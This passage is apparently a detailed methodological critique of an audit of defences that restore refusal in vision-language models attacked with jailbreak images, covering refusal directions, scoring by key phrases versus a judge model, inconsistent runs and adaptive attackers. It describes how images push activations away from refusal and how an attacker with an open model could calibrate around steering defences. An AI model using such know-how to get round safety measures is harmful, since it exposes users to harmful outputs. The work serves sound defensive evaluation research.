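The rotations cancel, since W(read) QᵀQh = W(read) h. The decoders in both models also rescale activations by their length, which a rotation doesn't change. (This step includes a learned scale for each coordinate, but one can merge those scales into the next matrix before rotating.) The direction d becomes Qd, and with a random rotation in 5,120 dimensions, the cosine between d and Qd has a standard deviation of about 0.014.

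Models trained separately need not represent the same concept along the same direction. Subtracting LLaVA's vector from Pixtral's activations is therefore much like subtracting a random vector, and neither restored refusals in the audit. The experiment shows that a defender has to recalibrate the direction for each model, but not that the two models refuse in different ways.

A fairer test would first learn how to translate one model's activations into the other's. Researchers could run the same harmless text prompts through both models, giving activations aᵢ in LLaVA and bᵢ in Pixtral, and find the matrix M that minimises

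Σ ‖M aᵢ − bᵢ‖² + λ‖M‖²

The matrix M translates the direction d for use in Pixtral. M has about 26 million entries, so a few hundred prompts would not be enough to fit it. The prompts should be unrelated to safety, so that the translation isn't fitted to the result. The fitting objective includes a term that limits the size of M, so that M doesn't merely memorise the examples. The defence would then subtract the translated direction, M d, from Pixtral's activations.

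If the translated direction restored refusal, the two models would probably share a mechanism represented in different coordinates. If it failed even though M predicted activations well on new prompts, that would be evidence that the mechanisms differ. M doesn't have to be square, so the same test could include the Qwen models and compare LLaVA-1.5-7B with LLaVA-1.5-13B.

The audit never transfers a direction between two models of the same family, which is why the comparison within LLaVA matters. The advice to calibrate once per family therefore has no direct support, and a defender should calibrate on each model. LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B would be a good first pair to test because both are built on a 7B Vicuna decoder. Their coordinates probably still match closely enough to compare directions without mapping one model's coordinates to the other's.

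### How refusal and the image-induced shift overlap

The audit also compares the text-only refusal direction with the average image-induced shift in each model. Their cosine is positive in all fifteen cells, with a mean of 0.35 and a range of 0.17 to 0.65. Random vectors would have an average absolute cosine of 0.011 to 0.020, depending on the model.

The meaning of a positive cosine depends on which way the refusal direction, r, points. Its effect on refusal suggested that r points from refused prompts to answered ones. Yin and colleagues' explanation of the overlap supports this reading, since it describes both contrasts as running from refusal to compliance. The positive cosines therefore mean that an image moves activations partly towards those of text prompts that the model answers.

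Zou and colleagues had already compared image-induced shifts with their text-based safety direction in LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, and found that even blank images shifted harmful requests along it. The audit adds evidence from other decoders, though Yin and colleagues present its result as the first quantitative link between text-only refusal directions and image-induced shifts.

Partial overlap could explain why the same edit works in one model and fails in another. When a defence subtracts a vector of length m along the unit direction d̂, the activation moves back along r by

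m cos(d̂, r)

and the rest of the edit goes in other directions. Suppose a jailbreak prompt lies 3 units past the point where the model would start refusing, and the edit is 10 units long. With a cosine of 0.65, the activation moves back 6.5 units and the model refuses. With a cosine of 0.17, it moves back only 1.7 units and the model still answers. A moderate difference in overlap can therefore produce a large difference in refusal. The distance to the refusal point may also vary between models, so a low cosine could be enough in one of them.

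If this explanation is right, whole-shift subtraction and the text-only refusal direction should tend to succeed in the same cells. They do to some extent. In the audit's figures, their refusal recoveries correlate at 0.78 across the fifteen cells, compared with 0.27 for whole-shift subtraction and the attack residual. But the 0.78 depends heavily on Pixtral's middle and late layers, where both methods did very well, and it falls to 0.31 without those two cells.

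The fifteen cosines are also weaker evidence than fifteen independent results would be. Yin and colleagues calculate the probability of fifteen positive results by chance as 0.5¹⁵, or about 0.00003. This assumes the cosines are independent, but each model supplies three of them, and later layers build on the activations of earlier ones. With one independent result per model, the probability would be 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Each cosine is still far too large for two random vectors, so the overlap in these five models is unlikely to be an accident. How common the overlap is in other models is much less certain.

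The choice of prompts may have produced some of the overlap. The audit calibrates the shift on prompts that the model refused as text, so adding an image can't raise the refusal rate. The average shift is therefore likely to include some of the change from refusing to answering. Random vectors are also a weak baseline, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The directions for two unrelated contrasts, such as long versus short prompts and formal versus casual ones, might overlap more than random vectors do.

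Researchers could test whether the overlap explains the method's effect by splitting the average shift into the part along r and the remainder, then subtracting each part separately at the same length. If only the part along r restored refusal, differences in overlap could explain many of the differences between models. If the remainder also restored refusal, the image must also weaken refusal in a way that the text-only direction does not capture.

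The audit gives less support to the idea that an average direction works best when an image shifts every prompt in the same way. Yin and colleagues calculate a "shared-direction ratio" for each cell, which ranges from 0.53 to 0.94. Its correlation with the gain from whole-shift subtraction is −0.71, so the defence tended to do worse where the shifts had more in common. The correlation is negative largely because early layers have high ratios and small gains. The late layers alone show no clear pattern. Pixtral has the lowest ratio there (0.53) and Qwen2-VL-2B the highest (0.72), yet whole-shift subtraction gained at least 70 points in both.

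### Different results with the same decoder

Wei and colleagues tested five defences on LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B, which both use Vicuna as their decoder. If the decoder family determined how a defence performs, the two models should give similar results. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, on HADES prompts in which only the image is harmful.

| Defence | LLaVA-1.5-7B | ShareGPT4V-7B |
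|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 66.8 |
| ECSO | 44.1 | 49.0 |
| ShiftDC | 60.4 | 47.3 |
| CMRM | 52.6 | 10.8 |
| AdaShield | 35.2 | 11.6 |
| JRS-Rem | 35.3 | 9.2 |

The two models were almost equally vulnerable without a defence, but most of the defences worked much better on ShareGPT4V. CMRM moved from fourth place to second.

ECSO is the exception, as it failed at similar rates on both models. It replaces the image with a caption, and Wei and colleagues used LLaVA-1.5-7B to write the captions, so both decoders probably received much the same text. The models respond differently mainly when the image is present, so the cause is more likely to be how each one learned to use images. ShareGPT4V's training used more detailed captions than LLaVA's, but nobody has shown that this explains the result.

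AdaShield also did better on ShareGPT4V, even though it is a prompt and has no direction to calibrate. ShareGPT4V may be easier to push into refusing with any method. If so, a vector may work better on one model than another for reasons that have little to do with how well it fits each model's internal geometry.

Model size also matters within a family. On VLSafe, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave slightly more unsafe answers with the original images than with blank ones. Liu and colleagues found the reverse in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where 31.8% of answers were unsafe with the original images and 38.5% with blank ones. A method that calibrates on blank images may therefore capture a different share of the damage to safety in each model.

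### Why earlier papers found a single winner

The papers that introduced these methods mostly present the new method as the best on every model they tested. This may be because many of their models share a decoder. The next table counts the models built on Vicuna, assuming each version of MiniGPT-4 used its usual Vicuna decoder.

| Method | Models used to compare defences | Built on Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
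| CMRM | LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, ShareGPT4V | 3 of 3 |
| ShiftDC | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B, LLaVA-1.6-34B, Qwen-VL-7B | 3 of 5 |
| JRS-Rem | LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShareGPT4V-7B, InternVL-Chat-19B | At least 2 of 3 |
| ASTRA, NullSteer, SPO-VLM | LLaVA-1.5-13B, MiniGPT-4-13B, Qwen2-VL-7B | 2 of 3 |
| SafeSteer | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 2 of 3 |

At least half of the models in every row use Vicuna, compared with two of the five in the audit. The explanations behind the methods come from an even narrower set of models. Zou and colleagues developed their explanation of why images weaken refusal on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. Liu and colleagues observed the gap between text and image activations in three models, all of which use Vicuna. Wei and colleagues tested three Qwen models, but only with JRS-Rem. It lowered Qwen2-VL-7B's ASR on openly harmful HADES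 prompts from 14.9% to 2.8%, for example, but another method might have done as well.

Shared decoders can't be the whole explanation, because ShiftDC also came first on Qwen-VL-7B and LLaVA-1.6-34B, which don't use Vicuna. Another reason is the choice of baselines. Zou and colleagues compared ShiftDC only with AdaShield and ECSO, neither of which steers activations, and Liu and colleagues compared CMRM only with fine-tuning. Neither comparison could have shown what the audit found, which is that the ranking of steering directions changed from model to model.

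The rankings below first place in the earlier papers do depend on the model. On MM-SafetyBench questions with combined images, Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield beat ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Qwen-VL but lost to it on LLaVA-1.6-34B and ShareGPT4V. On the openly harmful version of these questions, Wei and colleagues found that JRS-Rem came first, followed by ECSO on LLaVA-1.5-7B and by CMRM on the other two models. CMRM even raised InternVL's ASR on openly harmful HADES prompts from 31.7% to 36.8%.

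Researchers could measure how much the decoder matters by running the audit's five candidates on several models built on Vicuna and several built on another decoder. If the decoder is the main cause, the ranking should vary less within each group than between the groups. The differences between LLaVA-1.5-7B and ShareGPT4V-7B, both built on Vicuna, suggest variation within a group could be large.

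### Possible causes and how to isolate them

The simplest explanation is that the same rule produces edits of different strengths in different models, even if the models refuse in the same way. The audit makes each edit as long as the shift that the image causes in the prompt's activations. If an image moves Pixtral's activations further, relative to their length, than it moves LLaVA's, Pixtral gets a stronger edit. Yin and colleagues don't report these relative lengths, and they varied the strength only on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Repeating that test on every model would show whether the ranking changes when each defence has a suitable strength. The test requires no new training, so it should come before experiments that need more compute.

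The decoders also learned to refuse through different kinds of training. Vicuna learned mainly by imitating ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. The Qwen chat models also went through preference training, which rewards better answers over worse ones. More thorough refusal training might produce refusals that persist when an image is added, or that a small amount of steering can restore. Qwen2-VL-7B's low undefended ASR fits this idea. However, Qwen2-VL-2B refused only 21% of the audit's jailbreak prompts when they had an image, about the same as the LLaVA models, so refusal training can't explain the results unless model size also matters.

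To test the effect of refusal training, researchers could give several copies of one decoder different amounts of it, attach the same image encoder and connector to each, train them on the same images and compare the defences again. Fine-tuning an existing VLM for safety would take less training, but the fully fine-tuned LLaVA models that Liu and colleagues tested gave almost no unsafe answers for a defence to prevent. Researchers would therefore need to test versions saved partway through fine-tuning.

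Connectors differ in how many vectors they pass to the decoder and in what those vectors resemble. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture and always produces 576 vectors. Qwen2-VL keeps more of the original resolution and merges each group of four neighbouring vectors into one. Pixtral also accepts pictures of different sizes and marks the end of each row with a special token. With more image vectors, the last token may place more of its attention on the image, which could lengthen the shift or change its direction.

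Some evidence suggests that the form of the vectors affects safety. The paper introducing the ETA method, cited by Zou and colleagues, reported that replacing image vectors with vectors from the decoder's vocabulary greatly reduced unsafe answers. But this doesn't show that connectors explain the ranking of defences. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-2B have quite different connectors, yet refusal fell by similar amounts in both during the audit, and the same candidate was best for both.

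Researchers could test the effect of the number of vectors without training. They could give Qwen2-VL or Pixtral the same picture at several sizes and measure the length of the shift, its cosine with the refusal direction and the effect of each defence. Testing the effect of the connector's design would require training two different connectors for the same decoder on the same data.

Differences in how closely the models follow instructions might explain why telling them to ignore the image works on Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral but not on LLaVA. Pixtral's accuracy on image questions suggests that it still uses the image despite the instruction, and the other four models seem to as well. With the instruction, those four scored 67% to 82% on English MMBench, compared with 33% to 42% without an image. If the test used the plain wording of the instruction, the emphatic wording might have had a larger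 effect.

A separate test of obedience could use harmless conflicts between text and image. The text might describe a red ball while the picture shows a blue one, and the instruction would tell the model to ignore the picture and name the colour. If obedience is the cause, models that answer "red" more often should also recover more refusals. If they don't, the instruction probably works as a general warning, to which some models are more sensitive than others.

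Wollschläger and colleagues found that text models can have several directions that control refusal. The number may differ between decoders. Several defences could each find a working direction in a decoder that has many, but a defence would have to match one more closely in a decoder that has few.

Pixtral's middle and late layers look like the first case. All three steering candidates raised refusal there from about 20% to at least 50%. The candidates may only have worked through a direction they share, however, and nobody seems to have counted the refusal directions in the audit's five models. To test this explanation, researchers could search each decoder for perpendicular refusal directions, place them in the columns of a matrix V and calculate how much of a defence's unit direction d̂ lies in the space they span:

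share = ‖Vᵀd̂‖²

The share is 1 if the defence moves the activation only along directions that control refusal, and 0 if it moves it along none of them. If the number of refusal directions explains the results, this share should be better than the cosine with a single refusal direction at predicting which defence works on which model.

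## How far the ranking of methods can be trusted

The ranking by Yin and colleagues depends on choices that could reasonably have been made differently, such as how to recognise a refusal and which questions to ask. Some of the ranking stays the same when those choices change, but the recommendation for Pixtral-12B changes.

### Key phrases and a language-model judge

Yin and colleagues' main score looks for a stock refusal phrase at the first generation step. They attribute it to Arditi and colleagues, but that team let the model write up to 512 tokens and searched the whole reply. Arditi and colleagues used the first token only as a quick estimate, to filter prompts and choose directions. They also had a classifier check each reply for harmful content, because a refusal phrase doesn't guarantee a safe answer. One reply in their paper opens by declining to write a script for breaking into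 a chemical or biological facility, then outlines the steps for doing it. A score based on the opening words would count that as a refusal.

The phrase list can also miss refusals, such as a reply that changes the subject without apologising. Yin and colleagues therefore used a language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to label the replies in all fifteen cells as refusing or complying.

| | Key phrases | Judge |
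|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with a jailbreak image and no defence | 11–32% | 81–95% |
| Average gain from whole-shift subtraction | 41 points | 8 points |
| Cells where it beats the random control | 13 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The phrase list and the judge gave the same label to only 43% of replies. Most of this disagreement follows from the difference in how often each labels a reply a refusal. If the phrase list labels 20% of undefended replies as refusals and the judge labels 88%, including all of that 20%, they would still disagree on 68%. So the typical disputed reply contains no stock phrase, but the judge labels it a refusal.

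By the phrase list, the models complied with at least two thirds of the jailbreak prompts, but by the judge they complied with at most a fifth. The defence can therefore be just as effective by the judge's score, even though the gain in refusals is smaller. If the judge's refusal rate without the defence is 88%, a gain of 8 points cuts compliance by two thirds, compared with about half by the phrase list.

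Neither score is reliable enough to settle which is closer to the truth. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) measures how well automatic scorers agree with human labels on text models' replies, using Cohen's kappa (0% is chance agreement and 100% is perfect). Matching key phrases scored 37.3%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a close relative of the audit's judge, scored 39.0%. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 71.5%, GPT-4o reached 78.9%, and several small models fine-tuned for the task exceeded 80%. The audit could therefore have used a better judge at little extra cost.

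Even a judge that does well in such tests can fail on jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of four safety judges with 6,642 human labels and finds their accuracy close to chance across several attacks and models. This probably overstates the problem for the audit, because people labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out most easy refusals. The study also didn't test defences, which can change how a model words its replies.

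### Why the judge can't rescue the ranking

Yin and colleagues used the judge to check whether whole-shift subtraction raises refusal, and whether it does so more than a random direction. They kept the phrase list as their main score so that others could compare the results with those of earlier papers. They give no judge scores for the attack residual, the text-only refusal direction or the instruction, so the ranking of those candidates is based only on the phrase list.

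The judge's scores would have been little help in ranking the defences anyway. Each cell has 47 to 65 test prompts, and the undefended models already refuse 81 to 95% of them, so a defence could improve on only about 2 to 12 prompts per cell.

A ranking also needs a more accurate score than the control test does. In the control test, the random direction produced almost no gain under either score, so there was little for a scoring error to distort. In a ranking, each defence may change the wording of refusals, and the score may recognise some wordings better than others. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, express this kind of error as a formula for attack success rates. Applied to refusals, it becomes

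measured rate = s p + f (1 − p)

where p is the true refusal rate, s is the share of real refusals that the scorer recognises, and f is the share of other replies that it wrongly counts as refusals. Suppose two defences both restore refusal to 50% and f is 5% for both. If the phrase list recognises 90% of the refusals under one defence and 60% under the other, the measured rates are 47.5% and 32.5%. The first defence looks 15 points better although the two are equally good.

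A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make one look easier to attack when it isn't. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed 50% of the time on both systems and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the expected measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system and method, which Yin and colleagues don't do.

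Comparisons between models are also less reliable because the models may have been tested on different prompts. For each model, Yin and colleagues kept only the prompts it refused when they were given as text, so Pixtral's higher recovery could partly reflect an easier set. This matters less when comparing defences on one model, since every defence in a cell is tested on the same prompts.

### Two runs with different results

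Yin and colleagues ran whole-shift subtraction twice, and used the first run for the control test and the second for the ranking. At the middle layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised refusal to 61.9% in the first run and 34.9% in the second. Across all fifteen cells, the average gain was 41 points in the first run and 22 in the second.

The paper attributes the drop to the second run mixing the calibration prompts with the test prompts, but the numbers don't fit this explanation. This cell has 65 calibration prompts and 63 test prompts, so a mixed set would contain 128. The undefended rate of 15.9%, which is the same in both runs, is 10 refusals out of 63, and the defended rate of 34.9% is 22 out of 63. No whole number of refusals out of 128 gives either rate. Also, if including the calibration prompts has any effect, it should make a defence look better.

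Yin and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit on 40 prompts in the same cell. At the standard strength, the refusal rate was 32.5%, which is closer to the second run than to the first. If the two main runs used the same 63 prompts, sampling error can't account for a difference of 17 refusals, so something in the procedure must have changed, perhaps the direction or the length of the edit. The paper doesn't identify the change.

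The difference between runs is as large as many of the differences between defences. The table gives gains in percentage points, averaged over each model's three layers. The rival is the best other candidate, with either wording of the instruction.

| Model | Whole-shift subtraction, first run | Whole-shift subtraction, second run | Best rival, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 40 | 20 | 30, attack residual |
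| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 29 | 13 | 28, attack residual |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32 | 16 | 35, plain instruction |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 46 | 13 | 44, attack residual |
| Pixtral-12B | 56 | 47 | 57, emphatic instruction |

With its first-run gains, whole-shift subtraction would be first on three models and within three points of the leader on the other two, making it close to a single best method. This comparison across runs is unfair to the attack residual, because whatever strengthened whole-shift subtraction in the first run might have strengthened every steering candidate. Still, the finding that no method is best on every model depends on the second run, and readers can't tell from the published figures which run is correct.

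The drop also varies by model. Pixtral lost about a sixth of its gain between runs, while Qwen2-VL-2B lost almost three quarters. A uniform change in scoring or strength is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, and multiplying the second run's results by a constant wouldn't reproduce the first run's.

Random variation adds to the uncertainty. If two defences are about equally good but give different results on a share q of n prompts, the 95% margin for the difference between them is roughly

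1.96 √(q / n)

With q at 30% and 65 prompts, the margin is 13 points. The attack residual's lead over whole-shift subtraction at the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B, with 50 refusals against 24, is well outside that margin. The emphatic instruction's lead of one prompt at Pixtral's middle and late layers is not evidence that it works better. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) repeats a general warning that small evaluations make comparisons unreliable. The "±" beside each average in the audit's summary table is half the range across cells, not a confidence interval.

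### Accuracy on 98 questions

Yin and colleagues say the noise on their 98 Chinese-culture questions is about two points but don't derive the figure. If a defence changed 4% of the answers, one standard error would be √(0.04 / 98), or about two points, so their noise level may be a single standard error. The usual 95% margin would then be about four points, close to the largest loss for any candidate in any cell, which is 4.1 points.

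The random control reached the Pareto front at two of Pixtral's layers because the model answered more questions about Chinese culture correctly than with no defence, three more at one layer and four more at the other. These gains are noise, since a random vector should not improve the model's knowledge of the subject.

The recommendation of whole-shift subtraction for Pixtral rests on a difference of the same size, four fewer correct answers with the instruction. Even if only four answers changed, chance alone would move all four in the same direction one time in eight. All three Pixtral cells show the loss because they repeat a single measurement.

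### Pixtral with the English questions

Yin and colleagues didn't use the results from their 190 English questions to calculate the Pareto front. The next table compares the two candidates on Pixtral for both sets of questions, and each entry gives the result for whole-shift subtraction first and the instruction second. Without a defence, Pixtral correctly answered 64 of the Chinese-culture questions and 149 of the English ones.

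| Layer | Refusals | Correct, Chinese culture (98) | Correct, English (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 35 / 51 of 65 | 66 / 60 | 149 / 149 |
| Middle | 38 / 39 of 48 | 65 / 60 | 144 / 149 |
| Late | 35 / 36 of 47 | 67 / 60 | 148 / 149 |

The instruction causes no loss on the English questions, so whole-shift subtraction is no longer on the front in any Pixtral cell. This result is recalculated from the published figures; Yin and colleagues do not report it. Applying the same rule to all fifteen cells gives the following counts.

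| Candidate | Cells on the front, Chinese-culture questions | Cells on the front, English questions |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-shift subtraction | 7 | 4 |
| Attack residual | 7 | 7 |
| Text-only refusal direction | 2 | 2 |
| Emphatic instruction | 9 | 10 |
| Random control | 2 | 2 |

The paper doesn't specify which wording of the instruction produced its accuracy figures, and the recalculation assumes it was the emphatic one. If it was the plain one, a fair comparison would also use the plain wording's refusal rates, and whole-shift subtraction would again rank first in all three Pixtral cells. Running the emphatic instruction on the same 190 questions would settle this in minutes.

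The English results also weaken the claim that whole-shift subtraction is the only method whose utility loss stays within the noise in every model family. At Pixtral's middle layer it loses 2.6 points, tying with the text-only refusal direction for the largest loss in the English table.

That tie is part of a wider pattern, in which whole-shift subtraction and the text-only refusal direction have identical accuracy in all thirty entries, fifteen for each set of questions. The two vectors are clearly different, since their cosine never exceeds 0.65 and they produce different refusal rates in 13 of the 15 cells. Edits that change only a few answers can be expected to produce some identical scores, but the attack residual matches whole-shift subtraction in only 8 of the 30 entries, and the random control matches it in 11. Matches in all thirty suggest that the accuracy test applied one vector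 under both names, or that someone copied a column. If so, the accuracy of at least one of the two defences is unknown, and the published tables don't show which.

### What the tests leave out

Multiple-choice tests may not detect the damage that users would notice first, because a model can pick the right letter and still describe a photograph badly or refuse a harmless request about it. The scoring program looks for a marked answer and otherwise takes the first standalone letter from A to D, so a reply that begins "A temple" could count as choosing A. In earlier results, AdaShield greatly lowered some models' scores for free-form answers, which suggests that the choice of utility test matters most for the instruction.

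The attacker in the audit doesn't adapt to the defence. Yin and colleagues argue that the risk from one who does is limited because calibration uses only benign images and the length of the edit depends on the prompt. Neither feature would stop an attacker who has the same open model, because they could calibrate the direction from ordinary pictures as easily as a defender can, and then calculate the edit for their own prompt.

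Other researchers have tested defences against attackers who know how they work. Zhu and colleagues gave attackers NullSteer's steering vectors and strengths, and Zeng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on SafeSteer. ASTRA lost much of its protection in a similar test. Attackers without that knowledge can still do better than a benchmark's fixed prompts. Zhang and colleagues found that reformulating harmful requests without changing their intent raised the average rate of harmful answers from 7.43% to 18.36% across three models and three steering defences. The defence that does best on fixed prompts may therefore lose more protection than others when attackers adapt.

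The audit also covers only open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Independent researchers can't steer closed models, but they could test the instruction on them to see whether at least the instruction's results carry over to larger systems.

### Which results hold up

The advantage over a random direction is the most reliable result because it appears under both scores, although its size depends heavily on which score is used.

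The audit also gives good evidence that neither the attack residual nor the emphatic instruction is best in every setting. On Pixtral, the attack residual produced 60 refusals over the three cells, against 108 for whole-shift subtraction and 126 for the emphatic instruction. At the late layer of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the attack residual produced 50 refusals out of 65 and the emphatic instruction produced 20. Scoring errors would have to be very large, and differ greatly between defences, to reverse these results.

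The evidence that whole-shift subtraction isn't best everywhere is weaker because its results differ so much between runs. Within the second run, though, it clearly loses to the attack residual on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-2B. No candidate is best everywhere with either set of questions. One candidate is alone on the front in seven cells with the Chinese-culture questions and in six with the English ones, and in both sets those cells are split among whole-shift subtraction, the attack residual and the instruction.

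The results on the English questions also support recommending an instruction for Qwen2.5-VL, since it led to only two fewer correct answers. There is little evidence for preferring whole-shift subtraction on Pixtral.

### A comparison that would settle the ranking

A better comparison would test the original methods, using their inventors' code where it exists, alongside the audit's simpler versions. Researchers would use separate validation prompts to choose each method's layer and strength, with the same number of trials for every method. They would allow the same number of trials to choose the instruction's wording, and use that wording in every test.

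Researchers should test all models on the same harmful requests, including some that the models answer when given them as plain text, and report results for those requests separately. They should test with kinds of attack that were not used to calibrate any method. They should also check that answering each request would be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics in one benchmark and found only one whose answer would clearly break the policy it was meant to test.

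The models should write full replies, and the scorer should use three labels. *SpeechJBB* (2026), a benchmark for models that take speech, uses a suitable set: "refused", "jailbroken", and "deflected", the last for replies that go off topic without helping. In 360 comparisons with human labels, its judge confused refusals with jailbreaks only twice. Most of its errors involved deflections, which probably also explain the gap between the audit's two scores. Reporting deflections separately would show whether a defence makes the model refuse or merely become incoherent.

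People would need to label a random sample of replies for every combination of model and defence, including replies that the judge considers safe. The sample gives s and f for each combination, and researchers can then correct the measured rate:

p = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction becomes unstable when s and f are close, so it can't make up for a poor judge. Scoring by key phrases would still be useful for comparison with older work. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) reports results under both a phrase list and a language-model judge, so readers can see whether a conclusion depends on the scorer.

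Testing each model on 1,000 harmful prompts would reduce the margin of error for the difference between two defences from 13 points to about 3.4, assuming the defences give different results on 30% of the prompts. Researchers should repeat calibration with several random samples of prompts and publish the result for every prompt. Readers could have traced the causes of the difference between the audit's two runs and of the identical accuracy columns if its per-prompt results had been public.

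Utility tests need free-form questions as well as multiple-choice ones. MM-Vet, which Zeng and colleagues break down into six capabilities, would show whether a defence harms one skill, such as reading text in images, even if the average barely changes. A set of harmless requests with alarming pictures would measure needless refusals. The safety and utility tests must use exactly the same edit, including its length.

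Each defence should then face three attackers: one with fixed prompts, one who can reword requests and see the replies, and one who knows the whole defence and optimises images against it. The researchers should set the largest acceptable utility loss before running any tests, then rank the defences that stay within it by corrected refusal rate, separately for each attacker. A method would count as the universal winner if no rival beat it by more than the margin of error on any model. The audit's main claim currently lacks support, but clear wins by different methods on different models would provide it.
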